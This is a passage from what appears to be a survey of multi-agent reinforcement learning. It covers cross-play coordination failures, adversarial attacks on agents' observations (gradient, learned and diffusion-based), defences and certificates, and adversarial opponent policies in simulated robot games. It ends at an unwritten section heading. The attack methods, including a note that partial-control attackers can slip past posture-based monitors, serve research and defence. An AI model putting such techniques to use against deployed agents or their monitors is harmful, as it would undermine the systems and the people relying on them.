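Many reinforcement-learning programs add a small bonus for entropy, or randomness in the choice of actions, to keep the agent exploring. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) nearly eliminated the Hanabi gap by raising this bonus in plain self-play.

They explain why with a game in which two players each choose one of three actions:

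$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & -2 & 1\\ -2 & 2 & 1\\ 1 & 1 & 1\end{bmatrix}$$

The team earns 2 points if both players choose the first action or both choose the second, and loses 2 if one chooses the first and the other chooses the second. It earns 1 whenever either player chooses the third. Ordinary self-play settles on one of the two matches worth 2, so half the pairings between agents from different runs score −2. If a large entropy bonus keeps both players close to random, every run comes to favour the third action. With a partner who chooses uniformly, that action earns 1, while the first and second average a third of a point. After training, the researchers remove the leftover randomness by making each agent always take its most likely action.

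Forkel and colleagues prove that with a high enough bonus, training converges to the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy respects all the game's symmetries. The proof assumes that the policy is stored as a table and that each improvement is calculated exactly. An earlier version also covered the noisy steps of real training, but they withdrew that part after finding a mistake.

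The Hanabi experiments used neural networks, with four or five runs per setting. The low bonus was 0.01, and the high bonus was 0.05, or 0.08 with five players.

| Players | Low bonus, trained together | Low bonus, strangers | High bonus, trained together | High bonus, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
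| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With four players, agents from separate low-bonus runs scored almost nothing when paired, while agents from separate high-bonus runs did about as well as teams that had trained together. With two players, the score of 24.45 beat the previous record of 24.30, set by a specialised coordination method. Choosing by self-play scores alone would have favoured the low bonus at every team size.

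High-entropy training fails when good coordination requires a reliable partner. In Forkel and colleagues' version of the cat-and-dog game, Alice can signal, give up points to show Bob the animal, or quit and receive 1 point. When showing the animal takes 3 points, high-entropy training finds the best safe policy, which is to show it and net 7. When it takes 8 points, showing the animal would still net 2, but Bob guesses too randomly during training for Alice to risk it, and she learns to quit. In Yokai, a newer test game for coordination with strangers, the gap closed only when the entropy bonus was so high that the agents could hardly learn.

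All the high-bonus agents came from one training program, so their excellent scores with each other don't guarantee good scores with a person or with someone else's agent. Wolski and colleagues tested part of this worry by training other-play agents in Yokai with 22 variants of the code, which differed in details such as network type, initial weights and learning-rate schedule. Among the 11 variants that learned the game well enough, pairs of separately trained agents averaged 4.89 when both came from the same variant and 4.85 when they came from different variants. The test resembles pairing agents from competent programmers who agree on a method, because it excluded the other 11 variants and every agent used other-play.

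### Overcooked and unfamiliar states

A cross-play gap can appear even when the partners have no conventions to disagree about. Gessler and colleagues show this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, each connected to two numbered bulbs. Every button lights its odd-numbered bulb for one animal and its even-numbered bulb for the other, so Bob only has to read the bulb. Agents trained in self-play still failed with unfamiliar partners, because each Alice had settled on certain buttons and her Bob had never learned how to respond to the other bulbs. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

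To see how much of the gap in Overcooked has this cause, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten in "state-augmented self-play". At intervals during training, they had the agents in the second group play with each other, saved every tenth state of those games, and started further self-play from the saved states. These agents never learned from games with each other, but they practised in situations that a stranger might leave them in.

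| Kitchen | Ordinary, trained together | Ordinary, strangers | Augmented, trained together | Augmented, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two of the five kitchens had almost no gap. In Forced Coordination, the extra practice closed nearly all of the gap. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked mostly tests whether agents can handle unfamiliar states and is a poor benchmark for coordination. That seems too strong for Coordination Ring, where the cooks have to agree on a direction and 71 points of the original 118-point gap remained. The design also favored the extra practice, since the saved states came from games with the same agents that later served as the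 strangers.

Even where the objection is right, the failures may still be partly due to the shared reward. In zero-sum self-play, each copy gains by steering the other into positions it handles badly, so training keeps producing new situations. But once two cooperating copies find a routine that works, neither gains by leaving it, as Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) add in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* that agents in cooperative self-play actively avoid a partner's weak spots, because exposing them would lower the shared reward. Cooperative agents may therefore meet fewer kinds of situation in training and fail in ordinary positions they have never seen.

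Gessler and colleagues tested coordination more directly in the OvercookedV2 kitchens where only one cook can see the recipe. Scores there can fall below zero. The Grounded Coordination kitchens are a longer version of the cat-and-dog problem. The informed cook can signal without a penalty, such as by leaving an ingredient on a counter, or give up some reward to press a button that shows the other cook the recipe. In the simpler of these kitchens, ordinary self-play agents scored 154 together and −55 with separately trained partners. Training in unfamiliar states raised the score with separately trained partners only to −17, and other-play raised it to 4. Fictitious co-play, which trains agents with a pool of frozen partners, reached 46, but its agents scored only 64 with copies of themselves.

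Other kitchens have no such button, and the agents learn whether they chose the right dish only after each delivery. Agents trained separately have to invent a code while they play, so no fixed convention can solve the problem. In the wider of these kitchens, self-play agents scored 194 with their training partners and −30 with unfamiliar ones. The best score with unfamiliar partners was 23, by fictitious co-play. Unfamiliar states alone don't explain the gap in the new kitchens.

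Conventions can also conflict seriously when no information is hidden. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* uses a task in which four agents start in the middle of a small, fully visible grid and must reach four different goals. There are 24 ways to assign the agents to the goals. Ordinary self-play scored 990 with familiar partners but 77 with unfamiliar ones, and fictitious co-play reached only 236 with unfamiliar partners. The paper's method penalises training partners for entering certain states, which forces them to find other routes and assignments, and then trains the main agent with all of them. It scored 982 with familiar partners and 957 with unfamiliar ones, so it prevented most of the loss from conflicting conventions in this task.

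### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

None of these experiments has a competitive counterpart on the same board, though Diplomacy comes closer. Diplomacy is a board game of conquest on a map of Europe, in which all players write their orders at the same time and then reveal them. In the "no-press" form, the players can't talk. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play, with no human games, on a two-player version and on the full seven-player game.

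The two-player version, France against Austria, is zero-sum. DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand, and averaged 78% of the points after a correction for luck. But an opponent that the researchers trained to exploit DORA won 90.5% of games.

In this seven-player, mixed-motive game, only one player can win outright, but nobody can make much progress without temporary allies. An attack often needs support from a neighbour's army, and the support order must match the attack exactly, so the support fails if the allies expect different moves. If all seven players are equally good, each averages 14.3% of the points.

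A single DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, a strong program built on records of human games, scored 11.0%. A single SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored 1.1%. Whichever program was alone did badly, so we can't tell from these results which was the better player. Against six copies of DipNet, a weaker imitator of human play, DORA scored 22.8%, more than an equal share, but SearchBot scored 49.4% against the same opponents.

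Bakhtin and colleagues also tested two DORA agents trained from different seeds against each other. The first scored 7.5% when playing with six copies of the second, and the second scored 3.2% when playing with six copies of the first. The two agents had apparently learned incompatible ways of playing, much like the Hanabi agents. In a two-player zero-sum game, exact equilibrium policies from different runs would be interchangeable.

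The two versions had the same board, the same rules and most of the same learning method, so they make a better comparison than Hanabi and chess. But the number of players changed along with the incentives, and the opponents were people in one test and programs in the other. The number of players probably isn't the whole explanation, since self-play had already produced superhuman agents for six-player poker, where alliances matter much less. A cleaner experiment would change only whether the two players' rewards have the same sign or opposite signs. Neither the Diplomacy study nor Lanctot and colleagues' work on grid games does this, since the grid games share their controls but have different rules.

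Human data repaired much of the damage. When Bakhtin and colleagues started from networks trained on human games and then applied a limited amount of reinforcement learning, the resulting agent scored 36.3% among six SearchBots. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, found that a human starting point wasn't enough by itself, because further self-play still drifted away from the way people play. They therefore built a permanent pull towards human play into the objective:

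$$\tilde u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is player $i$'s ordinary reward, $\pi_{-i}$ are the other players' policies, and $\tau_i$ is a policy that imitates human games. The last term measures how far the agent's choices depart from the imitation policy, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that term. When $\lambda$ is small, the agent mostly pursues reward, and it imitates human play more closely as $\lambda$ grows. During planning, the program draws $\lambda$ at random for each player to account for a range of people, then picks its own move using a low $\lambda$.

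The resulting agent, Diplodocus, entered a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six anonymous humans. DORA had done poorly when similarly outnumbered by human-like programs. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores of the 48 participants that played more than two games.

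## Attacks on what a single agent observes

The oldest attack on trained policies slightly alters an agent's input, such as the pixels of a video-game screen, without changing the game itself. It can make even agents that trained alone fail badly, so some of the brittleness of game-playing agents probably comes from their neural networks, whether the agents' rewards were shared or opposed.

### The gradient attack

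At each step the agent sees $s_t+\delta_t$ in place of the true state $s_t$, but the environment moves on from $s_t$. The attacker wants the alterations that lower the agent's expected return the most:

$$\min_{\delta_0,\delta_1,\dots}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\right]\quad\text{where } a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t+\delta_t)\ \text{ and }\ \lVert\delta_t\rVert\le\epsilon$$

The norm is usually the largest change to any single number in the input. With $\epsilon=0.01$, each pixel can change by up to 1% of the range from black to white.

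This problem is hard to solve exactly, because an alteration now affects every later state. Early attackers solved an easier one, in which they altered each picture separately to push the network away from its preferred action. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, borrowed the fast gradient sign method from research on image classifiers. It works out whether raising each pixel would increase or decrease the network's error $J$, then moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases it:

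$$\delta=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J\big)$$

A classifier's error can be measured against the correct label for each training image. Game screens have no such labels, so Huang and colleagues assumed that the action the policy ranked highest was correct. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing policies, still describes the attack using this assumption.

Suppose a policy for Pong, the table-tennis video game, has only four inputs, $x=(0.6,\,0.5,\,0.4,\,0.3)$. It multiplies them by the weights $w=(0.5,\,-0.3,\,0.2,\,-0.4)$, adds the results, and moves the paddle up if the total is positive and down if it is negative. The total is 0.11, so the paddle goes up. An attacker with $\epsilon=0.1$ lowers the inputs that have positive weights and raises the others, which gives $(0.5,\,0.6,\,0.3,\,0.4)$. The total falls by 0.14 to −0.03, and the paddle goes down.

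The attack gets stronger as the number of inputs grows. Huang and colleagues' networks took in four pictures of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If a linear policy had that many weights, all of the same size $m$, an attack that changed each input by $\epsilon$ would shift the output by $28{,}224\,\epsilon m$. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the output by $\sqrt{28{,}224}\,\epsilon m$, or $168\,\epsilon m$, so the attack would be 168 times as strong as noise that looks the same. Deep networks aren't linear, but they are often close enough to linear over small changes in input for the method to work.

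Huang and colleagues attacked policies for four Atari games, trained with three algorithms. In many cases $\epsilon=0.001$ cut the score by half or more. Ordinary image files store brightness in 256 levels, about 0.004 apart, so saving the altered screen as one would erase changes this small. Huang and colleagues also tried large changes to a few pixels. In one Pong example, the best alteration was a fake ball below the real one. An attacker who could not inspect the victim's network could train another policy for the same game and use its gradients. This was less effective but still lowered scores significantly in most games, even when the two policies were trained with different algorithms.

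Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, compared gradient attacks with random noise in Pong. Noise of up to 0.02 hardly affected the agent and had to reach about 0.05 to do serious damage, while gradient attacks succeeded with much smaller perturbations.

### Attacking at chosen moments

In Pong, a wrong move doesn't matter when the ball is at the far side of the screen. Kos and Song therefore attacked only when the agent's estimate of its future reward was high, which usually meant it was about to score. They altered about 120 frames per game, and the attack was very effective. Altering every tenth frame, or about 125 per game, did little harm.

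Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, chose the moments by how strongly the agent preferred its best action to its worst:

$$c(s)=\max_a \pi(a\mid s)-\min_a \pi(a\mid s)$$

When $c(s)$ exceeded a threshold, the attacker altered the image so that the agent would take its lowest-ranked action. Across five Atari games, attacking an average of 25% of the time steps did as much damage as attacking all of them.

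They also tried to steer the agent to a state of the attacker's choosing. A video-prediction network predicted the screen after various sequences of actions, and a planner picked the sequence that ended closest to the target. The attacker then altered the picture to make the agent take the first action of the plan, and planned again from the new state. For targets up to 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It worked less well in the other two, Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate.

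### The strongest attacker within a limit

These attacks rely on rules of thumb, so an agent that withstands them may still fail against a stronger attack. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process to define the worst case. It adds to the ordinary model a set $B(s)$ of observations that the attacker may show the agent in place of each state $s$. The attacker is a function $\nu$ that picks an observation from $B(s)$, and the agent draws its action from $\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s))$.

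The paper's smallest example has three states and two actions. In state 1, the second action earns a point and leads to state 2. In states 2 and 3, the first action earns a point and moves the agent to the other of the two. Every other choice earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that always chooses correctly has a return of 100.

The attacker can now show any state in place of any other. If it shows state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when the agent is in state 2 or 3, every action is wrong and the return is 0. An agent that ignores its observations and chooses each action by coin toss gets 50 with or without the attacker, which is half the ordinary return. An agent that always takes the first action gets 100 if it starts in state 2 or 3, but 0 if it starts in state 1. No policy based only on the current observation is best from every starting state. This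 example uses no neural network, so a perfect image-reading network would not remove the weakness.

Once the victim's policy is fixed, the worst attacker is itself the solution to a reinforcement-learning problem. As with an opponent in a game, the victim becomes part of the environment. The attacker's "action" is the observation $\hat s$ that it shows, its reward is minus the victim's, and the next state follows

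$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)$$

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained attackers this way against simulated walking robots. Unlike most earlier attacks on observations, this one needs no gradients from the victim's network. A four-legged robot called Ant averaged 5,687 points without an attack and 5,261 with random noise. The best earlier attack made the robot stand almost still, with a score of 268. The learned attacker made it walk backwards, with a score of −872.

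### Penalties, learned attackers and certificates

One defence is to train the agent on altered observations, an approach that *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) counts among the most widely studied. In early work, Kos and Song found that a Pong agent retrained this way resisted gradient attacks larger than those it had trained on, but they warned that slower, more thorough attacks might still work.

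The simple version of this defence did badly in Zhang and colleagues' 2020 experiments. An ordinary agent controlling Hopper, a one-legged robot, scored 3,168 without an attack and 733 under the strongest one. An agent whose observations were attacked in half its training steps barely learned to hop, scoring 174 without an attack and 42 under the strongest one.

Their alternative was a smoothness penalty. For each state visited in training, the program searches for the permitted alteration that changes the policy's action the most, and adds the size of that change to the training loss. They justify the penalty by proving a bound on the return that any attacker can take away:

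$$\max_s\big[V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\big]\ \le\ \alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

Here $V_\pi$ is the return without an attacker, $\tilde V_\pi$ is the return under the worst-case attacker, and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ measures how far the attacker shifts the action probabilities. The constant is $\alpha=2\left[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\right]\max|R|$. The bound is a reason to use the penalty, but it is a poor guarantee. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802 and the return can't exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless the attacker is limited to shifting the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point.

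The 2021 paper instead trains the agent and a learned attacker in alternation. It also gives the agent a memory, since a false observation is easier to spot when the agent can compare it with earlier observations. Each cell in the table below gives the average score without an attack, then the score under the worst of six kinds of attack. All the agents trained with a learned attacker have a memory.

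| Robot | Ordinary training | Smoothness penalty | Learned attacker | Both defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3167 / 636 | 3705 / 1076 | 3487 / 1224 | 3291 / 1772 |
| Walker2d | 4472 / 1086 | 4487 / 2908 | 3920 / 3219 | 3842 / 3239 |
| Ant | 5687 / −872 | 4292 / 2511 | 5612 / 716 | 5359 / 3765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7117 / −660 | 3632 / 3028 | 5766 / 2485 | 6157 / 4806 |

The penalty halved HalfCheetah's normal score but didn't lower Hopper's or Walker2d's. Combining both defences produced the most robust agent for every robot and lowered the normal score by at most about 14%. Memory alone didn't help, as an ordinary agent with memory still scored −513 with Ant and −886 with HalfCheetah under attack.

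All these scores come from attacks that the researchers tried, so a stronger attack could lower them. A certificate covers every attack within the limit. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues calculated upper and lower bounds on a network's outputs over all permitted alterations of a picture. If the bounds show that the preferred action always scores highest, no alteration in $B(s)$ can change the agent's choice.

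They certified every action of their penalised agents in Pong and in Freeway, a road-crossing game, against changes of at most one brightness level per pixel. They also certified 98.4% of actions in Bank Heist and 47.5% in Road Runner. The penalty didn't lower the agent's perfect score of 21 in Pong, but it lowered the score in Freeway from 34 to 30 and in Bank Heist from 1,308 to 1,235. An action without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable. Another version of their Pong agent had no certified actions, yet it also scored 21 under attack.

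Certifying an agent's actions is easier than certifying its score. If every action in a game is certified, as in Pong, the score is certified too. But a single uncertified action may take the agent to a state that never occurred in the test games, where nobody has checked its next action. Zhang and colleagues considered a certified reward impossible for most reinforcement-learning tasks.

### Training against physical forces

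A robot may also fail because the world differs from the simulator, even if its sensors are perfect. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, treat such differences as extra forces. A slippery floor, for example, acts on a walking robot much like a push on its feet. They train a second agent that applies forces to chosen points on the robot and earns the negative of the robot's reward. The two take turns to learn, with the other one frozen:

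$$\max_{\mu}\min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a^1_t,a^2_t)\right]$$

Here the robot's policy $\mu$ chooses $a^1_t$ and the adversary's policy $\nu$ chooses the force $a^2_t$. This is a zero-sum Markov game like Littman's. The forces change the true state, which the robot observes correctly.

The resulting policies coped better with changes in the robot's mass and in friction, neither of which had varied in training. They also lost almost no performance in normal conditions. The best HalfCheetah policy scored 5,444, compared with 5,093 for ordinary training, and the best Hopper policy scored 3,590, compared with 3,614. But the adversary's strength has to suit the task. Pinto and colleagues note that a very strong adversary makes learning unstable, and an unreasonably strong one can prevent the robot from ever succeeding. The method isn't designed to protect against false sensor readings.

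Researchers were still working on how to limit the adversary's strength in 2026. Lee and Lee (2026) report in *Taming the Adversary* that adversaries without a limit often ruin performance in normal conditions. Their adversary maximises the robot's accumulated cost divided by the accumulated squared force, so pushing harder raises this ratio only if the cost grows proportionally faster than the squared force. On a simulated double pendulum, their controller had the lowest cost of the methods they compared at every level of force, but its advantage was smaller on an easier single pendulum.

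In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) vary the strength of training attacks from state to state. In their example, an attack that a robot could easily survive in an open field would make it impossible to cross a narrow bridge, and the robot would learn nothing from failing every time. They therefore limit each attack so that the agent can still recover a set fraction of the gap between the worst-case and normal return. Intermediate values of this fraction produced policies that resisted attacks of many strengths and kept their normal performance. This method did better than training with attacks of fixed or random strength.

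### Changing what the picture shows

By 2025, the best defences for agents that read images could withstand quite large bounded attacks. Some use a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise in steps, to reconstruct the true screen from the altered one and the frames before it. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, tested one such agent in Freeway, where an undefended agent scores 34.1 without an attack. The defended agent scored between 28.5 and 30.8 under several bounded attacks, some of which changed pixels by up to 15 brightness levels.

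Sun and colleagues argue that the defences look good because bounded noise rarely changes what an image shows, such as whether a pedestrian is present. Their attack instead uses a diffusion model to generate realistic frames with different content. One version keeps most of the true scene but might delete the pedestrian from a crossing. The other generates a consistent false history in which the car has already passed the crossing. This second version cut the defended Freeway agent's score to 10.6. In Pong, where the worst possible score is −21, it kept the scores of all five defended agents they tested below −20.

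Not all of this counts as brittleness. A person who had to steer by the false video would also drive on, so no policy could be expected to do better with the same input, although a competent agent might notice if a pedestrian vanished between two frames.

According to *TCRL* (2026), existing defences mostly protect the agent's reward and often neglect its safety constraints, especially when attacks at successive time steps are correlated. Sun and colleagues say that training with a learned attacker takes a lot of computation and does not scale to images.

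### Who can alter the input?

Sun and colleagues' attacker knows the victim's policy and its defences, sees the true state in real time, and replaces each observation before the agent receives it. Weaker attacks need less knowledge, but *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that attackers are usually assumed to be able to reach the agent's observation channel or infer what passes through it. *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017) noted that a practical attacker is unlikely to succeed in altering every observation.

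An attacker who has broken into a robot's camera feed could perhaps do all this, but might also be able to take over the motors. Huang and colleagues suggest that someone could attack a self-driving car from outside by painting the road, but the attacker couldn't change the paint for each frame. Another player in a game, or another driver in traffic, can normally change what the agent observes only by moving, and Gleave and colleagues limited their adversary to this.

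## Adversarial opponents in two-player contests

Gleave and colleagues gave an attacker control of one robot in four simulated two-player games. In two of the games, it learned to beat well-trained opponents without ever standing up.

### The robot contests

The games run in a physics simulator. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out between a kicker and a goalkeeper. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids compete in a round arena, and one wins by staying on its feet until the other falls. Sumo Ants is the same contest with four-legged robots. Each robot senses the position, speed and contact forces of its own joints, but only the position of its opponent's joints.

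The designers of these games had already published agents for them, each trained against random older versions of its opponent for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze one agent as the victim, which left the adversary with an ordinary single-agent problem, and trained the adversary with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The adversary received a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing. It trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as the victim, in about eight hours on four processor cores.

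In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary played the blocker and won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker against the same runner. The adversary drops to the ground in a contorted position without trying to block, and the runner falls over without being touched.

If the runner and its normal blocker had been in equilibrium, no blocker could have won more than 47% of games against that runner. So self-play had not produced a policy with the minimax guarantee, even after at least 680 million steps. Gleave and colleagues suggest that self-play may settle at a local equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing its policy slightly. An adversary that starts from random weights can end up with a completely different policy.

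The attack was less reliable in Sumo Humans, where a robot that lies down loses at once. Against one victim, the adversary learned to kneel stably in the centre of the arena, and the victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against the other two victims, the attack won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best normal opponents won. All three victims came from the same training method with different random seeds, so a victim's weaknesses may depend partly on chance.

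These robots had no human champions to compare with, unlike the superhuman Go programs that later lost to the same kind of attack.

### Why the runner falls

In the experiments that paired separately trained agents, many failures occurred because the agents had learned to rely on their training partners. Gleave and colleagues rule out this explanation for their victims because they could beat a range of normal opponents.

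To test whether any strange opponent would confuse the attacked policies, the researchers tried one that moved at random and one that didn't move at all. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo. In Kick and Defend, they won as many as 30% to 50% of games, presumably because the kicker often misses anyway. The adversary's wins in that game are therefore weaker evidence than its wins in You Shall Not Pass.

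The adversary might also have won by getting in the runner's way. The researchers tested this with a "masked" runner, which used the same network but always received a typical starting position in place of the opponent's real one. Masking raised the normal blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%, but against the adversary, the masked runner won 99% of games. The ordinary runner had therefore been losing because of what it observed, not because the adversary physically blocked it.

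The runner's network had not learned to ignore the pose of a robot lying on the floor. An ideal reasoner can ignore any information that doesn't help, so having more information never makes it do worse on average.

The results also form a loop. The adversary beats the runner, the runner narrowly beats the normal blocker, the normal blocker beats the masked runner, and the masked runner beats the adversary. Gleave and colleagues found this surprising because professional footballers and sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs, so one might expect players in the simulated versions to rank from best to worst too.

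They also recorded the victim's activations, the numbers that its hidden units produce at each step. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from 20,000 steps of play against a normal opponent, then used it to estimate how probable the activations in other games were. The victim's activations were least probable against the adversary. They were only slightly more probable against the random opponent, yet that opponent almost never won in You Shall Not Pass, so unfamiliar input alone doesn't explain the defeats. The adversary had found particular unfamiliar positions that make the victim fall.

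Gleave and colleagues suspected that a victim is easier to attack when it observes more of its opponent's body. The victim observes 24 numbers for the joint positions of a humanoid opponent and 15 for those of an ant. As they predicted, the attack did much worse in Sumo Ants than in Sumo Humans. But the two bodies also differ in other ways. For example, a four-legged robot is probably harder to topple.

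### Retraining against one adversary

The obvious defence is to train the victim against the adversary. In You Shall Not Pass, this reduced the adversary's win rate to around 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. Gleave and colleagues then trained another runner against both opponents, chosen at random for each game. This runner also resisted the adversary, but it lost 57% of its games to the normal blocker, compared with slightly under half before the extra training.

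They then froze each retrained runner and repeated the attack. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. Retraining had taught the runner to handle one opponent, and the attacker could search again for another weakness. The new adversaries also beat the original runner, so the weakness they exploited probably existed before retraining.

After the defence, the new adversaries win by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first one won without contact. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that retraining protects against attacks that work by confusing the victim, and they hoped that training against a growing pool of adversaries would work better.

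### Games that are not zero-sum

Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games because even an optimal policy may be exploitable in a collaborative game such as driving. Someone who keeps stepping into the road can hold up a well-driven car indefinitely, but the car is still right to stop. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy can't be exploited, so a large enough loss to an adversary shows that a better policy exists.

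Many competitive games aren't exactly zero-sum, however. Both players may receive the same penalty for a draw, or earn points along the way for things like gathering resources. An adversary that maximises only its own reward may then do well without harming the victim. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, train it to maximise the difference between the two players' returns:

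$$\max_{\pi_\alpha}\ \big[V_\alpha(\pi_\alpha)-V_\nu(\pi_\alpha)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\alpha$ is the adversary's policy, $V_\alpha$ its expected return and $V_\nu$ the victim's. Suppose that one plan earns both players 5 points, while another earns the adversary 4 and the victim nothing. The first plan scores higher under the older attack's objective, and the second scores higher under the new one. The attacker must know the victim's rewards, but not its observations or its network. Guo and colleagues used this method against agents in StarCraft II, a war game they describe as far more sophisticated than earlier targets.

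In a zero-sum game, $V_\nu=-V_\alpha$, so the formula just doubles the old objective. In a common-payoff game, the two returns are equal, so the difference is always zero and the adversary learns nothing. Training it to minimise the shared reward doesn't help either. When Lauffer and colleagues tried this in a coin-collecting game, the adversary stopped collecting coins.

### Predicting the victim's next move

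Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the adversary an extra reward for making the victim act differently than it would without the adversary. Adversaries trained this way won more often than those from the original attack in You Shall Not Pass and in a simulated game of Pong.

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, trained a second network to imitate the victim during the attack. At each step, the imitator predicts the victim's next action and passes the prediction to the adversary. In an enhanced version, the imitator also learns to play well against the adversary.

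They compared this enhanced version with two earlier attacks on the same victims, playing 1,000 games per pairing. The table gives the percentage of games each opponent won.

| Game | Normal opponent | Gleave and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Bui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28 | 48 | 80 | 89 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38 | 56 | 68 | 67 |
| Sumo Humans | 7 | 22 | 36 | 72 |
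| Sumo Ants | 39 | 10 | 2 | 3 |

The original attack won 56% of games in You Shall Not Pass in the new tests, compared with the 86% that Gleave and colleagues reported. Their figure came from the best of five training runs, which may explain part of the difference. The normal blocker also did worse in the new tests, winning 38% instead of 47%, so the conditions must have differed. The 86% figure is better read as an achievable win rate than a typical one.

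In Sumo Ants, all three attacks won less often than the normal opponent, but the two newer ones drew most of their games. The victim won about 44% of games against the normal opponent and about 20% against either newer attack. According to Bui and colleagues, an ant can easily get a draw by jumping to the ground without touching its opponent, so the victim's low win rate against the newer attacks doesn't show that the attackers played well.

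Bui and colleagues also hid the victim's position from the trained adversaries. In You Shall Not Pass, the normal blocker's win rate fell from 38% to 1%, because it could no longer see whom to block. The original attack still won 48%, and the two newer ones won 65% and 68%, about the same as before, so these adversaries apparently don't need to react much to the runner. But in Sumo Humans, the win rate of the attack from Guo and colleagues fell from 36% to 1%, while that of the attack with the imitator fell only from 72% to 66%. In that game, the imitator's predictions seem to have replaced what the adversary could no longer see.

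### Attackers who see more or control less

Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, gave the adversary access to the victim's network. In a football simulator where each of two agents controls a whole team, the adversary could receive the victim's action probabilities, its estimate of its future reward, its internal activations, or all three at each step. The reward estimate is useful because one side's expected future reward is roughly the negative of the other's, so the adversary can use it to estimate its own.

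Casper and colleagues attacked 20 victims. Adversaries with access to the victims' activations did as well after 5 million training steps as the ordinary attack did after 50 million, and they did better with further training. Developers have this access but outsiders rarely do, so Casper and colleagues present the method mainly as a way for developers to find weaknesses before an attacker does.

Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, consider an attacker with only partial control, such as someone who has hijacked a robot that sometimes still follows its own program. At each step, the robot follows the attacker's policy $\tilde\pi$ with probability $\epsilon$ and its normal policy $\hat\pi$ otherwise:

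$$\pi_\alpha(\cdot\mid s)=(1-\epsilon)\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s)+\epsilon\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)$$

With $\epsilon=1$, this is the original attack. A smaller $\epsilon$ limits the damage but makes the attack harder to notice. A robot lying on the floor in a wrestling match is easy to spot, even in a still picture. In a different robot sumo game, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker with $\epsilon=0.2$ kept the match much closer to its normal range of positions than a fully controlled attacker with the same win rate. An adversarial policy can therefore win without the bizarre behaviour of the early examples, and a monitor that only looks for odd postures might miss it.

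### Defences with a proof

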